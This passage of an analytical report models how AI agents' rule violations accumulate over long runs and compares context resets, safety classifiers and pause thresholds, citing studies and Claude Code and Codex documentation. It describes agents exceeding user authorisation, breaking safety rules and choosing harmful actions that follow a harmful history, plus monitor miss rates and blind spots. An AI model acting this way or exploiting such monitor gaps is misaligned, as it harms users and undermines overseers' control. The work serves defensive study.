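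If hazard fell during a task, scheduled resets would increase the risk of failure. But differences between tasks can make hazard appear to fall when it doesn't. In a model Zhao analysed in November 2026, each task multiplies a common hazard by its own fixed difficulty. A fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 is then compatible with any shape $k$ of 0.6 or more within individual tasks, so the fit sets a lower limit on $k$ but no upper limit. In one of Zhao's simulations, the hazard within each task was constant ($k = 1$), yet a Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a shape of 0.532.

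The ambiguity is serious for anyone deciding about resets. If violations followed a pooled curve with a shape of 0.6 and the risk for a whole job was 50%, splitting the job into ten runs would change the risk in Zhao's model as follows.

| Shape within each job | Risk in one run | Risk in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% |

All three rows describe agents with the same pooled curve. The 29% in the last row is well above the 6.7% calculated earlier for $k = 2$ because some jobs are so risky that even short runs often go wrong.

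### What repeated runs can add

Researchers can run the same task several times to see how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. Two runs expose the agent to twice the cumulative hazard of one. If the hazard within a task is constant, the chance that both runs succeed on tasks of a given length should therefore equal the chance that a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. If $k = 2$, the matching tasks are only 1.41 times as long. In general the factor is $2^{1/k}$, so researchers can estimate $k$ by comparing the success curve for single runs with the curve for two successes in a row.

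Zhao applied this to METR's two public sets of run-level data (41,629 and 24,008 runs). No version of the main analysis gave a confidence interval entirely within the range of falling hazard. For the most capable models, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the basic analysis pointed to rising hazard for all five in the older data and nine of ten in the newer. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, to guard against shared technical problems, the counts were five of five and three of five. But when he restricted the newer data to tasks with measured rather than estimated human completion times, none of the ten models showed a significant rise.

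These results assume that runs of the same task are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, that the success curve has the shape METR assumes, and that decisions to repeat or exclude runs did not depend on their outcomes. If runs of the same task tended to succeed or fail together, the hazard would appear to rise. Zhao's check for such dependence was weak, and in simulations it detected an excess correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time.

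The estimate also assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as that part would be on its own, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. If longer tasks are harder from the first minute, the success rate falls steeply with length even when the hazard never rises during any task. Data that record only whether the whole task succeeded generally can't distinguish this from a rising hazard.

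### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with a chain of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it had to multiply the previous result by a number from one list and add a number from the other. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

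The model had to do the same calculations in both cases, so the drop from 87% to 72% can't be due to the extra steps being harder. In a follow-up, Zhao varied the parts of the prompt separately. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists, although they added only 144 tokens. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect. Asking that model for more steps also appeared to lower accuracy when the lists stayed the same length, though this comparison also changed the prompt's wording slightly.

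The hazard also rose during the run, at least for some of the chains. If a model accumulates hazard no faster in the second half than in the first, its chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of its chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the chance of getting all 48 right was on average about 50 percentage points below that square. This comparison uses only runs of one length, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption.

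Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The failure rate returned to between 1.4% and 4.6% for each block of six steps, the level of a short task. This is the closest these experiments come to a successful scheduled reset. However, a real agent may have only its own intermediate result to start from, and if that result is wrong, the new run will start with the error.

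The new task also had shorter lists, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of removing the model's earlier reasoning. If long lists cause the problem, much of it may remain when an operator clears the context and pastes the full 1,000-step plan back in. In that case, it would be better to give each run only its own part of the plan. The evidence is limited to two fairly small models doing sums, with no tools and no rules to break.

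### Long contexts and broken rules

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of violations. Each of its 103 scenarios begins with a task and a safety rule, such as deleting a data file but backing it up first. Either a short or a long history follows. The long one has 56 to 160 messages, about 6,000 tokens of harmless conversation on subjects such as the literature of Kyoto. The user then asks the agent to resume the task, and either repeats the rule or leaves the agent to remember it.

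The table shows how often each model completed the task while breaking the rule, averaged over five repetitions.

| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
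| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 31.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 25.0% | 17.5% |

This is good evidence that the length of a run itself makes models more likely to break a rule, because the task and the rule stayed the same throughout and the long history contained no earlier violation to serve as a precedent. For most of the models, repeating the rule removed nearly all of the added risk. A reset that restates the rule should do the same, but repeating the rule uses fewer resources and doesn't discard the agent's work.

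The experiment doesn't provide a value for $k$. It compares only two lengths of history, and the rule applies at only one point, when the agent is about to delete the file. Most of the intervening messages give the agent no chance to break it. The long history is also idle talk, whereas a working agent's context is mostly its own actions and their results, which may distract it more or remind it of the task.

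Shen and colleagues also prove a condition under which an agent deployed indefinitely is certain to break a rule eventually. On each occasion when the agent could break the rule, its hazard, given a clean record so far, must be at least some minimum, and these minimums must add up to infinity. Even a fixed minimum of one in a million is enough. If the hazard instead starts at one half and halves on each occasion, the sum is finite and the agent has about a 29% chance of never breaking the rule. The sum is infinite for every Weibull hazard, including those with $k$ below 1, which fall over time. A falling Weibull hazard can therefore postpone the first violation for a long time but can't prevent it. The proof doesn't establish how long the first violation takes, and a reset that keeps lowering the hazard can invalidate its premise.

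*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how often models followed rules at six points in a scripted debugging session, from turn 5 to turn 25. A policy document gave each model eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but it avoided bullet points in 73% of responses at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25.

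These figures suggest a hazard that grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns, or $k$ of about 2, but they include runs with earlier violations. A response with bullet points at turn 10 was still in the context at turn 16, where the model could imitate it. Gamage acknowledges that this could inflate the decline and proposes a test with all earlier violations removed. Until someone runs that test, the figures may reflect deviation-triggered escalation as much as length.

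The general claim in the title is also stronger than the data support. Most of the decline came from the rule against bullet points. At turn 25, Mistral Large 3 still obeyed the rules against headings, first-person pronouns and the word "however" at least 87% of the time. Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag even at turn 5. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any depth, while GPT-4o-mini broke at least one in every trial, so neither result is a reason to prefer a particular run length.

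Gamage's data suggest that an operator should measure run length in tokens. The amount of text in the context predicted failures, and adding the number of turns did not improve the prediction. A step that returns a long log file may therefore use up far more of a run's budget than one that returns "done". The kind of text also mattered, so two contexts of the same length may not be equally risky. In two models, adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools increased violations, but filler of similar length accounted for only 38% of the increase in one model and none in the other.

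Gamage proposes capping sessions or repeating the rules before a "Safe Turn Depth", which is 10.6 turns for Mistral Large 3. The name is misleading, because the model breaks the rule half the time at that depth. It already broke the rule in 27% of responses at turn 5. None of the tested depths would be safe for an operator who tolerates violations in only 5% of responses.

### Violations that come early

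Some evidence suggests that long runs are not the main source of unsafe behavior. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in 1,072 workplace scenarios, with another model playing a user who pressed them to cross a safety boundary. On average, 47.1% of episodes ended up unsafe. Of the 170 unsafe episodes the researchers examined in detail, 93 (54.7%) went wrong within the first two turns.

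Episodes lasted at most four turns, however, so the first two were half of the time available. A constant hazard that made 47.1% of episodes unsafe would put about 58% of the first violations in the first two turns, close to the observed share. The finding shows that an agent under pressure can break a rule almost at once, but it isn't evidence that the hazard falls.

In a smaller but more informative follow-up, Jia and colleagues ran 180 scenarios twice, first with a limit of four turns and then with a limit of ten. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If the hazard had been constant and the episodes had used all their turns, the share should have reached about 76%. The gap could mean that agents that resist the first few requests usually keep resisting. It could also arise because the scenarios differ in difficulty, or because some episodes ended before the tenth turn.

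The increase was larger in scenarios designed to test stability over many steps, from 62.9% to 80.0%, though this was also less than a constant hazard would predict. In scenarios about drifting from the original goal, the rate stayed at 62.9%. A cap of 50 steps would do little for an agent under this kind of pressure, since most violations come long before it.

### When the later work causes the rise

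A reset helps only if the context causes the rise in hazard. Suppose an agent spends 900 steps sorting invoices and the last 100 releasing payments, some of which lack required signatures. Its hazard rises sharply towards the end, so a Weibull curve fitted to its violations would have $k$ well above 1. Resetting the agent before the payments wouldn't make them safer, because a fresh agent would face the same missing signatures and the same incentive to pay anyway. The $m^{1-k}$ formula would predict a large benefit from splitting the work into ten runs, but the actual benefit would be zero.

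An operator can't separate the two causes using records of ordinary jobs, because the context is always longest when the agent reaches the last steps. Instead, the operator can give two groups of agents the same late stretch of work, with identical files and instructions, but let only one group keep the context from the earlier steps. If both groups break rules equally often, the work is the cause, and requiring approval for risky actions will reduce violations more than a reset will. Shen and colleagues' comparison of short and long histories and Zhao's test on the second half of the arithmetic chain both follow this design.

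The test needs many runs when violations are rare. In the running example, a fresh agent has about a 5% chance of a violation in a 50-step stretch. If a long context doubles this to 10%, the operator needs about 430 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 43,000 steps, not counting those needed to produce the long contexts.

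## Why resets matter far more when one violation makes the next more likely

In the simplest model of deviation-triggered escalation, an agent breaks rules at rate $a$ per step while its run is clean, and at a higher rate $b$ once its context contains a violation. In the running example, $a$ is 0.001. If $b$ is 0.05, a contaminated run produces a violation about every 20 steps. The run stays contaminated until someone resets the context or the job ends.

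### The chance of a clean job stays the same

Resets don't change the chance of finishing a job without a violation, because the hazard jumps only after the first one. With or without resets, the 1,000-step job still has a 36.8% chance of no violation, and the budget at a 5% tolerance is still 51 steps. If a single violation would be a disaster, the operator can only shorten the job or use a more reliable agent, as under constant hazard.

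This holds only if violations alone trigger the jump in the violation rate. Suppose an ordinary task error, such as misreading a file, also raises the rate to 0.05, and the agent makes one such error per 1,000 steps on average. The chance of at least one violation in the job then rises from 63.2% to 86.2%. Resetting every 50 steps lowers it to 80.3%, and resetting immediately after every task error returns it to 63.2%.

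### How many violations follow the first

Escalation does change the number of violations. Let $P = 1-(1-a)^N$ be the chance that a job of $N$ steps has at least one. On average, the agent completes $P/a$ steps before it either commits its first violation or reaches the end of the job, counting the step of the violation itself. The remaining $N - P/a$ steps are contaminated, and each adds $b$ violations. The expected total is

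$$E = P + b\left(N-\frac{P}{a}\right).$$

In the running example, $P/a$ is 632 steps, which leaves an average of 368 contaminated steps. The expected number of violations is 0.632 + 0.05 × 368, or 19.0. But 36.8% of jobs have no violations, and the rest average about 30.

A reset after every violation returns the agent to rate $a$, so the expected total is $aN$, or 1.0. Scheduled resets give a total in between, because a contaminated run stays contaminated only until the next reset. The totals in the table are the sum of the formula's results for each run, and they leave out any extra steps a fresh run needs to get started.

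| Policy | $b$ = 0.001 | $b$ = 0.01 | $b$ = 0.05 | $b$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | 1.0 | 4.3 | 19.0 | 74.2 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Reset every 50 steps | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Reset after every violation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the first column, $b$ equals $a$, so the hazard is constant and all four policies give the same result. In the third column, the same resets prevent 16 to 18 violations per job. An operator who knows only $a$ can't tell which column applies.

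Without resets, making the agent less likely to repeat a violation is also worthwhile. Halving $a$ lowers the expected total from 19.0 to 11.0, and halving $b$ lowers it to 9.8.

### What a single reset is worth

Suppose an agent has just committed a violation with $R$ steps left. If nobody resets it, it will commit $bR$ more violations on average. If the operator resets it now and after every later violation, it will commit $aR$. The difference is

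$$(b-a)R.$$

After a violation at step 400 of the running example, 600 steps remain, and resetting after this and every later violation prevents 29.4 violations. Resetting only this once, and leaving the run contaminated after the next violation, still prevents 22.1, whereas under constant hazard resetting prevents none.

Let $c$ be the loss from a reset and $L$ the loss from a violation, in the same units. Resetting is worthwhile if $(b-a)R$ is greater than $c/L$. If the loss from a reset is a twentieth of the loss from a violation, resetting is worthwhile with as few as two steps left, but if the losses are equal, it is worthwhile only with 21 or more steps left.

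Resetting a clean run gains nothing under this model, however many steps remain, because the fresh run has the same rate $a$. When the operator isn't sure whether a run is contaminated, the expected saving is the saving for a contaminated run multiplied by the probability that this run is contaminated. At step 400, a reset still prevents an expected 2.9 violations if that probability is only 10%.

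The formula assumes that a reset returns the rate to $a$. If the fresh run has a different rate $a'$, the saving is $(b-a')R$. The saving is zero if the work itself caused the high rate, for example because the remaining payments all lack signatures. It can be negative if the reset discards a rule. Clearing the record may also leave the original mistake in a file or database. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested this problem on 319 saved agent states.

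The same comparison applies when deciding whether to restart an agent that seems to be failing its task. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that a monitor that predicts failure with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often a fresh attempt succeeds with the remaining budget. Suppose half of all attempts would fail, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. If fresh attempts never succeed, the success rate falls by 5 points because each false alarm discards an attempt that would have succeeded. If fresh attempts succeed 80% of the time, the rate rises by 35 points.

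Jain and Vedam also tried restarts on 19 issues from a Python mathematics library. For one model, a restart after 16 calls appeared to raise success by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from one failed attempt on one task. A second model lost 42.29 points. None of the 103 comparisons they examined met their standard for statistical confidence. These results show that $c$ can be large when a restart throws away work that was about to succeed, but they concern task success and don't measure how many violations a reset prevents.

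*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that resetting the code environment during long data-analysis tasks helped where the agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well. This fits the formula, but the way the study grouped tasks could produce the same pattern by itself. It sorted them by their accuracy without a reset, then used that same accuracy as the baseline for measuring change. A task that went badly by chance would tend to look better after a reset even if the reset did nothing.

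### How often to reset when nobody detects violations

Scheduled resets make sense when the operator can't tell whether a run is contaminated. In a run of $n$ steps, the chance of a violation is about $an$, and on average about half the run is still to come when one happens. Contamination therefore adds roughly $a(b-a)n^2/2$ violations per run, as long as $an$ is small. Spread over the steps of the run, the cost of resets and added violations is

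$$\frac{c}{n}+\frac{a(b-a)Ln}{2}.$$

Longer runs reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{a(b-a)L}}.$$

With $c/L$ = 0.05, the best interval in the running example is about 45 steps. The job then has about 2.1 violations and 21 resets, for a total loss equivalent to 3.1 violations. A perfect triggered policy needs only one reset on average, and its total loss is equivalent to 1.05 violations. About half of the difference comes from resetting runs that were still clean, and the rest from the extra violations that occur in contaminated runs before their next scheduled reset.

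The interval depends on $b$ only through a square root, so a rough estimate of $b$ is enough. If the estimate is four times too high, the interval is about half as long as it should be, and the combined loss from resets and added violations rises by about a quarter. As $b$ approaches $a$, the best interval grows without limit. It is more than 300 steps at $b$ = 0.002, and at $b = a$ the operator should never schedule a reset.

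### Detectors that miss violations

A triggered reset requires someone or something to detect the violation. The detector doesn't have to catch the first one, because a contaminated run soon produces another. Suppose it catches each violation with probability one half, regardless of what it missed before. After a missed violation, the run stays contaminated for 40 steps on average before the detector catches a later one. The expected number of violations in the job is then 1.9, compared with 1.0 with a perfect detector and 19.0 with no detector.

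This assumes that the detector's misses are independent. If the detector has a blind spot, a run might start with a kind of violation the detector can't recognise and keep repeating it. The table gives the expected number of violations per job in both cases.

| Share of violations caught | Independent misses | Same kinds missed every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 5% | 10.7 | 18.4 |
| 13.6% | 5.8 | 17.2 |
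| 50% | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| 83% | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 89% | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Four of these detection rates come from Anthropic's tests of auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions before they run and blocks those it considers dangerous or unauthorised. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change with session length. A person who has to approve every action is therefore least likely to catch a dangerous one late in a long job, when the run has had the most time to become contaminated.

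The 83% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It could also be higher than the sample suggests, because the set contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards.

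The misses may not be independent either. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Such a message stays in the session, where it could mislead the classifier again. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its model of contaminated contexts. The software that runs tool calls catches badly formed ones, but it runs well-formed calls with the wrong content without raising an error, so the model gives the two kinds of error separate recovery rates.

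Scheduled resets are a good defence against blind spots because they don't depend on detection. If a detector always misses the same half of violations, adding a reset every 50 steps lowers the expected total from 11.4 to 1.6. If its misses are independent, the same schedule lowers the total only from 1.9 to 1.4. An operator who doesn't know which kind of detector they have should therefore use both scheduled and detection-triggered resets when $b$ is much larger than $a$.

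The classifier's false alarms would do little harm. Anthropic found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, which would give about four false alarms per job in the running example. About one alarm in six during a clean run would be real. Even so, resetting after an alarm at step 400 would prevent about five violations on average, while the reset itself counts as 0.05 violations ($c/L$ = 0.05). The classifier's more suspicious first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of the unauthorised actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Resetting after each of those blocks would mean about 85 needless resets per job, which count as more than four violations, and would prevent fewer than 0.2 violations.

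### Per-step targets

Escalation also changes how reliable each step must be. Suppose the operator wants to keep the expected number of violations over 1,000 steps to 0.05. With a perfect triggered reset, $a$ must be at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. Without resets, each first violation brings about $bN/2$ more on average, because it happens about halfway through the job. The target therefore becomes stricter by a factor of about

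$$1+\frac{bN}{2},$$

which is 26 in the running example. The agent would need an $a$ of about 0.0000019, or one violation in 520,000 clean steps. With scheduled resets every 50 steps, the target is 0.000022, a little over twice as strict as with triggered ones.

The gap in required testing is just as large. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.00005 takes about 60,000 steps without a violation, while showing that it is at most 0.0000019 takes about 1.6 million. Measuring $b$ is much easier because violations are common in contaminated runs. If $b$ is 0.05 and the steps are independent, about 1,800 contaminated steps are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. A developer can produce those steps by planting a violation in the context, without waiting for the agent to commit one.

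The factor applies to the expected number of violations. Keeping the chance of *any* violation to at most 5% still requires the target of 0.000051 derived for constant hazard, with or without resets.

### Retrying a failed task in the same context

Contamination can also carry over from one attempt at a task to the next. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, considers an agent that makes a fixed number of tool calls and fails if any of them goes wrong. Its first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$. After a failure, the record of the failed attempt stays in the context and lowers the chance of success on every later attempt to $p_1$. The probability of succeeding within $K$ attempts is

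$$p_0+(1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right].$$

The first term is the probability of succeeding on the first attempt, and the second is the probability of failing that attempt and then succeeding on at least one of the remaining $K-1$. If the operator clears the context before each retry, every attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$, and the probability of at least one success is $1-(1-p_0)^K$.

Yang proves that clearing the context is always better when there are at least two attempts. The printed proof has its inequality signs reversed, but the result is correct. The difference between the two probabilities is

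$$(1-p_0)\left[(1-p_1)^{K-1}-(1-p_0)^{K-1}\right],$$

which is positive because $p_1$ is smaller than $p_0$. With $p_0$ = 0.761, $p_1$ = 0.113 and three attempts, the chance of success is 81.2% in the same context and 98.6% with clean ones, an improvement by a factor of 1.21. Yang chose these values to match a coding benchmark, which on the model's assumptions implies an error rate per call 7.1 times as high after a failure.

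The 98.6% is probably too optimistic for real tasks. The model gives every task the same chance of success, but an agent that fails a task because it is too hard will often fail again from a clean context. Yang lists this as a limitation of the model, along with the assumption that a context is either fully contaminated or clean.

Retrying also differs from continuing after a violation in two ways that favour the reset. The operator can see from a failed test that the attempt went wrong, and so doesn't need a separate detector. One successful attempt also completes the task, however many failed before it, whereas a clean retry can't make up for a disclosed record.

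### When recovery comes before failure

Wang and colleagues describe a chain with clean, contaminated and failed states. Unlike in the two-state model, the first error is harmless in itself and failure is permanent. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing and a chance $r$ of recovering. The chance of avoiding failure for 100 steps rises from about 0.1 when $r$ = 0 to about 0.6 when $r$ = 0.25. Wang and colleagues chose these parameters to illustrate the idea, not to fit data.

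Recovery helps because it competes with failure. A contaminated run eventually fails, instead of recovering first, with probability

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+r}.$$

That is 1 without recovery and 1/6 with $r$ = 0.25. Errors are just as frequent in clean runs, but most no longer lead to failure. Over a long job, though, the run becomes contaminated again and again, so with $r$ = 0.25 the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without failing is still about 1%.

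Detecting an error counts as recovery only if the response removes the error from the agent's working state. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A deviation was flagged in 29 of them, and in 34 the agents responded to signs of trouble, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind the error, so the problem came back in another form. We can't estimate $r$ from this sample because it leaves out runs that recovered and succeeded. But it shows why telling an agent to replan is a poor substitute for a reset if the faulty belief stays in the context.

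### Stops after repeated blocks

Claude Code's auto mode has a documented trigger of this kind, but it stops the agent without resetting its context. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, auto mode pauses after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. Users can't change the thresholds.

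The pause works only if someone is there to answer. Anthropic's original description of auto mode said that a run with no user present would end when it reached a threshold. The current documentation says that in a non-interactive run with no tool set up to handle approvals, Claude skips the blocked action and keeps working. The longest unattended jobs may therefore have no triggered stop.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar mechanism, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A reviewing agent judges requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex works. Codex interrupts the current turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Any result other than a refusal sets the count of consecutive refusals back to zero.

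These thresholds suit an agent that attempts violations at most steps, not one that attempts a violation about once every 20 steps. Suppose the classifier reviews every step of a contaminated run and blocks 83% of attempted violations. At $b$ = 0.05, three blocks in a row would take about 14,600 steps on average, and the twentieth block would come about 460 steps after the first. At $b$ = 0.9, three in a row would take five or six steps on average. Codex's limit of 10 in 50 is a refusal rate of 20%, so it would also rarely stop an agent that attempts a violation on 5% of reviewed actions.

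In practice, both products let many routine actions through without review, so violations make up a larger share of the actions they do review. If one step in ten goes to review and every attempted violation is among them, three blocks in a row come much sooner, after about 220 steps at $b$ = 0.05, but by then the agent has attempted about 11 violations.

Blocking without resetting still prevents most of the harm. If a blocked attempt contaminates the context as much as a completed violation would, the running example has 19.0 attempts per job, and a classifier that misses 17% lets 3.2 through. Resetting after every block reduces this to 1.2 attempts, of which 0.2 get through. The benefit of resetting would be smaller if a block made another attempt less likely.

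Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code recommend a triggered reset, but the trigger is task errors and the user has to do the reset. After two failed corrections of the same problem, the guide advises the user to clear the context and start again with a better prompt that includes what they have learned. It says that a clean session almost always does better than a long one full of corrections, but gives no measurements. In the two-state model, waiting for a small number of violations before each reset adds few expected violations. In the running example, resetting at every third violation instead of at every one gives 2.8 expected violations, compared with 19.0 without resets.

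## Evidence that earlier deviations raise later risk

Resetting an agent after a violation is worthwhile only if the violation itself makes later ones more likely. An agent may break more rules after its first violation because the record of it stays in the context, or because the job was risky from the start or became harder at that point. Job records alone can't be used to tell these causes apart. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers write a deviation into the history and compare the agent's later behavior with its behavior after a clean history.

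### Wrong answers in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a long task made of very easy steps. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave common five-letter words whole-number values between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its value to a running total. Of the seven models, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15.

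Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the job went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes didn't automatically make later answers wrong.

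Even when the history contained no mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Length did little harm to bigger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

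The decline was gradual, but the two-state model has a single jump in risk. If every mistake adds a little risk, a reset after the first mistake prevents less than that model predicts, and resets become more valuable as mistakes accumulate.

Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on didn't show the effect, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Prompting other models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

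The researchers also tested Gemma3 12B, a model without a reasoning mode, with a sliding window that keeps only the most recent turns in the context. The fewer turns the window kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. The window works like a reset on every turn. It suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but an agent halfway through a software project would lose much more useful information. The window also shortens the context, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from removing the mistakes.

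Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures in one benchmark, 33% in another and 48% in the third resembled it. This is weak evidence, because they classified the failures by hand from short descriptions and had no successful runs for comparison. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it keeps meeting the same obstacle in the task.

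### Failed attempts at the same problem

Reasoning doesn't protect against every kind of error. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems in maths, science, code and puzzles. Each model tried each problem from a clean prompt, then with a prompt that included one or two wrong attempts and an instruction to check them first. The wrong attempts came from strong open models, and the test used only problems that those models solved some of the time.

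On competition maths, wrong attempts in the prompt lowered most open models' scores by 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest drop, from 58.6% to 20.5% on one contest with one wrong attempt. Leading commercial models, which were tested only on maths, dropped much less. On the same contest, GPT-5 fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%. Differences in difficulty can't explain the drops, because each model was given the same problems with and without the wrong attempts.

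In the Game of 24, one of the puzzles, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Any solution can be written as a tree, so the researchers counted the edits needed to turn one solution into another. Solutions that the models wrote after a wrong attempt were closer to that attempt than solutions written from a clean prompt were.

Telling the models that the attempt was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. Even when GPT-OSS-20B had itself concluded that the attempt was wrong, it still did much worse than from a clean prompt. Two models from another family recovered at least partly in such cases. A harness that returns an error message after a failed or blocked action also labels the attempt as bad but leaves it in the context.

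Qwen3-32B shows the sharpest contrast with the running-total task. Its reasoning mode protected it from earlier errors in that task, but one wrong attempt cut its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 57.6% to 34.2%. This is probably because a model that reasons can compute the next total without being misled by an old one, which contains no argument, while a failed attempt contains a whole line of thought about the question the model has to answer. Debugging is more like the science questions, because the agent often returns to the same fault with its failed fixes still in its context.

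Cheng and colleagues also tested two ways of cleaning the context. In one, the model rewrote the wrong attempt before using it. In the other, it kept only the steps that seemed correct and useful, guided by a plan it had made without seeing the attempt. The table gives average accuracy over six open models, with prompts that didn't ask them to check the attempt.

| Problems | No earlier attempt | Wrong attempt | Attempt rewritten | Attempt filtered |
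|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 59.2% | 48.6% | 59.3% | 57.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 54.8% | 28.9% | 36.0% | 54.4% |
| Code | 69.1% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |

Rewriting recovered the whole loss in maths but only about a quarter of it in science. Filtering did better in science and recovered about half of the loss in code. On average, neither method did noticeably better than an empty prompt, and both at least doubled the computation. When a failed attempt contains nothing worth keeping, a plain reset works as well and uses less computation.

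### Harmful actions in the history

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested whether a history of harmful actions, rather than mistakes such as a wrong total or a failed proof, leads to further harmful actions. Each of its 100 scenarios lists three harmful actions that the agent has supposedly already taken. In one, a student has joined a chat to get leaked exam material, paid for it and used it to plan revision. The model then chooses from two safe actions, such as telling the instructor, and two harmful ones, which continue the misconduct or make it worse.

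Seventeen models made each choice under a neutral prompt and again with one extra sentence telling them to stay consistent with the strategy in the history. The table shows how often seven of them chose a harmful action.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Told to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
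| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |

Under the neutral prompt, eight of the 17 models chose harm at most 4% of the time, including the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The extra sentence raised the rate for those strongest models to 91–98%. When the history contained three safe actions instead of harmful ones, the sentence had little effect, and no model chose harm more than 8% of the time.

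Three violations in the history therefore had little effect on the strongest models by themselves. Zero harmful choices in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is still high for a single step but far below 90%. The danger came from an instruction that made the history a precedent. Developers may write such instructions for good reasons, such as making an agent follow the style of an existing project. Limiting the instruction to style would be a simpler remedy than resetting the context.

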